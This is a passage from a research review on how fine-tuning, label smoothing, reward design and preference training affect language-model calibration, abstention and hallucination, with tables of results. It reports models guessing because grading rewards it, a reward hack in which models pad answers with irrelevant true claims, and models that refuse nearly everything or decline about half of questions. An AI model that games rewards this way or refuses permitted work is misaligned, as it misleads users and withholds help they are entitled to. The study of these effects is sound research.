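The clearest evidence against ordinary SFT comes from researchers who fine-tuned base models themselves and used no later stage. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, attribute the resulting overconfidence to a loss of diversity in the model's internal features, the numbers from which its last layer computes token scores. They borrow a mathematical result which, under simplifying assumptions, limits the calibration error on new data to the error on the training data plus several terms, including

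d / σ_min

where d is the number of features and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, which is small when some features nearly duplicate others. With two standardised features whose correlation is r, σ_min is 1 − r. The term is 2 if they are unrelated and 20 if r is 0.9. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning reduces feature diversity, which would loosen this limit. A looser limit permits larger errors but doesn't cause them, so this remains a plausible explanation that lacks a direct test.

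Their remedy, label smoothing, changes the target of training. Ordinary SFT always rewards a higher probability for the target token, all the way to 100%. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the target and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary:

L = −Σₖ [ (1 − β) δₖ + β/K ] ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the model's probability for token k, and δₖ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the others. With β = 0.1 and only four possible tokens, the loss is lowest when the target token has a probability of 0.925 and each of the others has 0.025. The two losses then favor different models:

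| Probability of the target token (the rest shared equally) | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.925 | 0.078 | 0.349 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.374 |

On MMLU, smoothing with β = 0.1 reduced ECE from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral 7B and from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B, and changed accuracy by half a point or less. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) then repeated the comparison on a version of MMLU in 42 languages and included the base models. These results are for SFT on a Tülu 3 mixture.

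| Model | ECE, base | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, smoothed SFT | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | Accuracy, smoothed SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 44.1% |

Ordinary SFT increased ECE in all three models, and smoothing removed most or all of the increase. Confidence also rose in languages missing from the training data. In Yoruba, for example, it rose while accuracy stayed the same. The pattern was less regular on a harder multilingual exam, where ordinary SFT reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.150 in the base model to 0.129.

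Smoothing helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The 2025 study argues that small models with very large vocabularies have too few internal features to become highly confident, which leaves less overconfidence to correct. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions and measured success by calibration error. Smoothing discourages high confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so lower calibration error does not necessarily make errors easier to detect. A model whose probabilities show less confidence can also still write the same false sentence.

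## What can later training add that supervised examples cannot?

Later training can score the model's own answers, so it can encourage "I don't know" on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourage it on questions the model usually gets right, without labels prepared in advance. This works only if the training scores an abstention higher than an error. If only right answers earn points, reinforcement learning teaches a model to guess. Ordinary preference training often favors longer answers with more errors.

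### Why base models make errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why pretraining leads to false statements and why later training often fails to remove them. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their first result connects making true statements with judging whether statements are true. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of valid statements from the training text and errors drawn at random from all plausible ones. A base model can take this test if software counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The share of false statements in the model's own output then satisfies

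err ≥ 2 × misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ

Here "misjudged" is the share of test statements the model misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. A model that can't distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones misclassifies about half the test statements. If it is also well calibrated, nearly all the birthdays it generates will be false.

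No pattern predicts birthdays, so a model can learn only those it has read. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates how many it has missed. Suppose that the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times and that 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further mentions should then be of people the text never covered. A model that names a date for them will almost always be wrong, so a base model should make errors on at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact bound has some corrections:

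err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once and N is the number of examples. With s = 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person and no miscalibration, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million. The 20% figure is therefore a rule of thumb for very large datasets.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because the model is badly calibrated. If "I don't know" makes up 5% of the responses in the training text, the model gives 100% probability to a response that occurs 5% of the time, so δ is 0.95 and the bound falls below zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain.

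Adding abstentions to the pretraining text doesn't remove the bound, because those abstentions don't depend on what the model will fail to learn. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed "I don't know" labels had a similar result. To avoid errors without giving up useful answers, a model has to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, and it has to learn to do this in some later stage of training.

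### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' second argument is that the tests developers use to measure progress reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

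Such grading can hide large differences in how often models hallucinate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were equally accurate, each describing 38.8% of the subjects correctly. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of them and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering is worthwhile when

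q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t > 0, which simplifies to q > t, so the best strategy is to answer only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

| Threshold t | Points lost per error | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
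| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

### Objections to the incentive argument

Penalties discourage an error only if the model is unsure of its answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can give wrong answers by reproducing familiar human misconceptions, not only by guessing at random. A model that is 95% confident of a misconception will state it even under the strictest rule in the table. Instruction tuning usually makes models overconfident, which worsens this problem.

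The claim about developers' incentives also has weaker support than the mathematics. The survey of benchmarks shows that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't measure how much those scores influenced the training of any particular model. The framework is also simplified, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a biography with one false date as an error, the same as one that is entirely false, and it doesn't account for answers that hedge or leave out a doubtful detail.

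*I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea in the prompt rather than in the benchmarks. It states the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and leaves the model unchanged. This could help someone who uses a commercial model and can't retrain it, if the model's estimates of its own confidence are accurate enough to be useful.

### Scoring the model's own answers

SFT trains a model on responses that already exist, whereas RL scores the answers the model gives, so the same words can score well on one question and badly on another. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this to teach abstention, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

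For each question, the model writes a group of answers. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The table shows this for groups of four answers in which one answer is "I don't know". For comparison, it includes a two-valued reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else.

| Other three answers | Advantage of "I don't know", three-valued reward | Advantage of "I don't know", two-valued reward |
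|---|---|---|
| three right | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| one right, two wrong | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| three wrong | +1.73 | 0 |

With the three-valued reward, training encourages abstention whenever wrong answers in the group outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a one-point penalty. The two-valued reward never encourages abstention and discourages it whenever any answer in the group is right.

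Wei and colleagues trained models on questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without supplied documents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| ordinary SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
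| RL, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two models trained to abstain did so about equally often, but the RL model's share of right answers was 11 points higher and its share of wrong answers was 13 points lower. It was therefore much better at choosing when to abstain. With Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods had similar error rates (11.3% for SFT and 12.9% for RL), but the RL model got 18.6% of questions right and the SFT model got 9.8%.

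The comparison probably overstates the advantage of RL, because the SFT labels poorly reflected what the model knew. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target only if all 256 were wrong, so SFT trained the model to answer even questions it had got right only once by luck. Cheng and colleagues' stricter standard, which required ten right answers out of ten, would have produced a more cautious model. No one has compared the three-valued reward with the best supervised labels.

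SFT also did damage unrelated to abstention. Ordinary SFT reduced accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 83.0% to 16.3%. The model trained on "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of the problems. After RL with the three-valued reward, accuracy was 84.6%. SFT on the model's own written reasoning kept accuracy at 79.5%, so much of the damage probably came from training on answers without reasoning.

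The row for the two-valued reward is the clearest evidence here that RL can make abstention worse. Developers often use such right-or-wrong rewards to train models to reason. With this reward, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but wrong answers rose by 10.2 points because the model stopped abstaining. Kang and colleagues' models also guessed when an abstention earned no more than an error.

Developers can also choose how cautious a model should be. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and tested the Llama model on CRAG with retrieved documents. If abstaining earns a reward of *a*, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2.

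| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of 0, which gives the best result when the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. If each wrong answer subtracts more than about 1.7 times what a right answer adds, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 does better.

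Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstention a full point on questions that the model had answered wrongly all 256 times. This slightly lowered the average score of the model trained with the three-valued reward. They suggest that the labels marking these questions became outdated as the model's knowledge changed during training. Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in supervised labels. Scoring fresh answers during training avoids it.

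### Preference pairs that favor the facts

Preference optimisation also differs from SFT, because it shows the model a response to avoid. Its usual form, DPO, minimizes

L = −ln σ(βm), with m = ln[ p(w)/p(l) ] − ln[ p₀(w)/p₀(l) ]

Here w is the better response and l the worse one, p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards w and away from l. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off as m grows.

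DPO can add errors if the preferred response is just the one a judge likes more. Lin and colleagues tested this in the second half of FLAME, using Llama 2 70B. In the ordinary version, the model judged its own responses by how well they followed instructions. In the FLAME version, they added pairs chosen by a second judge, which checked the claims in several of the model's responses against retrieved documents. The most accurate response became the preferred one, w, and the least accurate became the rejected one, l, unless the two differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

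| Llama 2 70B after | Biography FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | FActScore, second set of prompts | FActScore, third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| FLAME's SFT, ordinary DPO | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
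| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

Ordinary DPO made biographies about 22% longer and added roughly eight wrong claims to each, but only three or four correct ones. FLAME's DPO stage, which used fact-checked pairs, also added more wrong claims than correct ones to biographies, so their score fell from 49.5 to 47.9. On the other two test sets, it added correct claims and slightly reduced the number of wrong ones. FLAME's DPO stage did better than ordinary DPO on all three sets, but the model's biographies were most accurate before any preference training.

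The effect of preference training also depends on where the better responses come from. In a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with retrieved documents as the better responses and the model's own biographies as the worse ones. FActScore fell from 35.7 after SFT to 23.5. It rose to 41.6 when both responses came from the model itself and were ranked by FActScore. Preference training, like SFT, can therefore teach a model to claim things it doesn't know if the preferred answers contain facts it never learned.

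Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, made two changes to DPO itself. GPT-4o-mini first labelled every response as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred response was hallucinated and the other was factual, the researchers swapped them. If only the preferred response was factual, they replaced m in the loss with m − λ and set λ to 100.

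The second change keeps the model learning to prefer the factual response long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped. DPO pushes the two responses apart in proportion to 1 − σ(βm), where m is the margin between them. With β = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, and a margin of 50, that factor is 0.007 in ordinary DPO and 0.993 after subtracting 100 from the margin.

The F-DPO method reduced hallucination in six of the seven instruction-tuned models tested. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

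| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased the rate in five of the seven. The large improvement in Qwen3 8B is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8), but a model could still learn to produce whatever GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

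The version of TruthfulQA with fixed answers doesn't depend on that judge or reward abstention. On this test, Qwen2.5 14B chose the correct answer to 50.0% of questions before further training, 58.5% after F-DPO and 39.3% after SFT on factually correct responses. This is good evidence that F-DPO works better than SFT on questions about common misconceptions, though it comes from one model.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

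Other researchers may not be able to reproduce results like these. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, including FLAME but not TruthRL or F-DPO, and none reproduced in full. FLAME's biographies scored higher than in the original study (54.2 against 47.9), but a judge preferred its responses to the ordinary model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% originally.

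The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and compared the results on four tests. Apart from one small gain in biographies and one misleading gain from very short answers, no method was significantly better than the original model. Training after each method's supervised stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and the share of supported claims in long answers by less than three points. The supervised stage had already set the format and length of the answers, which Amatya and colleagues think left later training little room to improve the scores.

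Two of the methods, FactGRPO and FAITH, made the model abstain much less often on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The original model declined 81% of 1,000 questions and got 15% wrong. After FactGRPO, it declined 41% and got 53% wrong. After FAITH, it never declined and got 95% wrong. Both methods use SFT before RL, so RL may not be responsible for the change. FAITH's supervised stage, for instance, trains the model on short correct answers.

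Flaws in the rewards are another possible reason for the poor results. FactGRPO rewards supported claims and gives little weight to relevance, so a model can raise its reward by adding true statements that don't answer the question. About 36% of its biographies contained such filler. A third method, KnowRL, gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. When Amatya and colleagues left out KnowRL's initial SFT stage, the model refused nearly everything by the end of training.

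These experiments used small trainable adapters and ran each method only once. They also used less training than the original studies, and FactGRPO received a tenth of its published number of steps. The results are therefore weak evidence about what later training could achieve at full scale, but they show that a reported gain may depend on the original setup.

### One model after each stage

The three released versions of OLMo 3 7B make it possible to follow a full-scale training process. Becker and colleagues tested them on WildHalu and biographies, and trained the same base model with Recall Rewrite for comparison. Refusals again count as fully supported in both FActScores, and the columns marked "approx." are calculated.

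| OLMo 3 7B after | WildHalu refusals | WildHalu false claims (approx.) | WildHalu FActScore | Biography refusals | Biography FActScore | Biography FActScore without refusals (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7 | 2,000 | 75.6 | 9 | 34.7 | 34 |
| SFT, DPO | 25 | 2,300 | 76.5 | 200 | 66.3 | 44 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 29 | 2,000 | 78.4 | 229 | 72.4 | 49 |
| Recall Rewrite (SFT only) | 40 | 1,400 | 82.5 | 120 | 56.6 | 43 |

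The later stages helped far more on biographies than on WildHalu. The model made about as many false claims on WildHalu after RL as after SFT, and the share of supported claims rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%. On biographies, most of the improvement came at the DPO stage, but the comparison doesn't show which preference pairs led the model to refuse.

Recall Rewrite scored higher than all three official versions on WildHalu but lower than the last two on biographies. Much of the gap on biographies comes from credit for refusals. When refusals are left out, Recall Rewrite and the DPO version score about the same. The official model after RL still made more true claims in each biography it wrote, about 18 compared with 10 for the model trained with Recall Rewrite, and a slightly larger share of its claims were true (51.8% against 47.3%).

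Supervised examples can therefore produce some of the same caution as later training, but in this case they lost more useful information. The comparison isn't controlled, because the official versions learned from millions of examples and Recall Rewrite used about 3,500. That difference may matter less than expected, since ordinary SFT on the same small dataset gave FActScores of 75.8 on WildHalu and 35.2 on biographies, nearly the same as the official SFT stage. Becker and colleagues did not test whether DPO and RL would add to the gains from Recall Rewrite.

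### Frontier models

Large commercial models also have trouble judging when to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. These were leading models in late 2025 but have since been replaced. They answered from memory under several scoring rules stated in the prompt. Some rules gave 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error.

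All four models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. On the penalty scale, each scored below zero under both of the stricter rules, so it would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty, the same method improved every model's score. When there was no penalty, the model instead chose the better of its two answers without abstaining, which also improved scores.

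Models from the same company can differ greatly in how often they guess. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than the later GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. But *KGHaluBench* reports that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half its questions, which it considers too many for a useful assistant.

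None of these results can be traced to SFT, because unlike the OLMo 3 comparison, they include no model versions from between the training stages. GPT-5-mini might abstain more than o4-mini because of different supervised examples, different rewards or a different base model.
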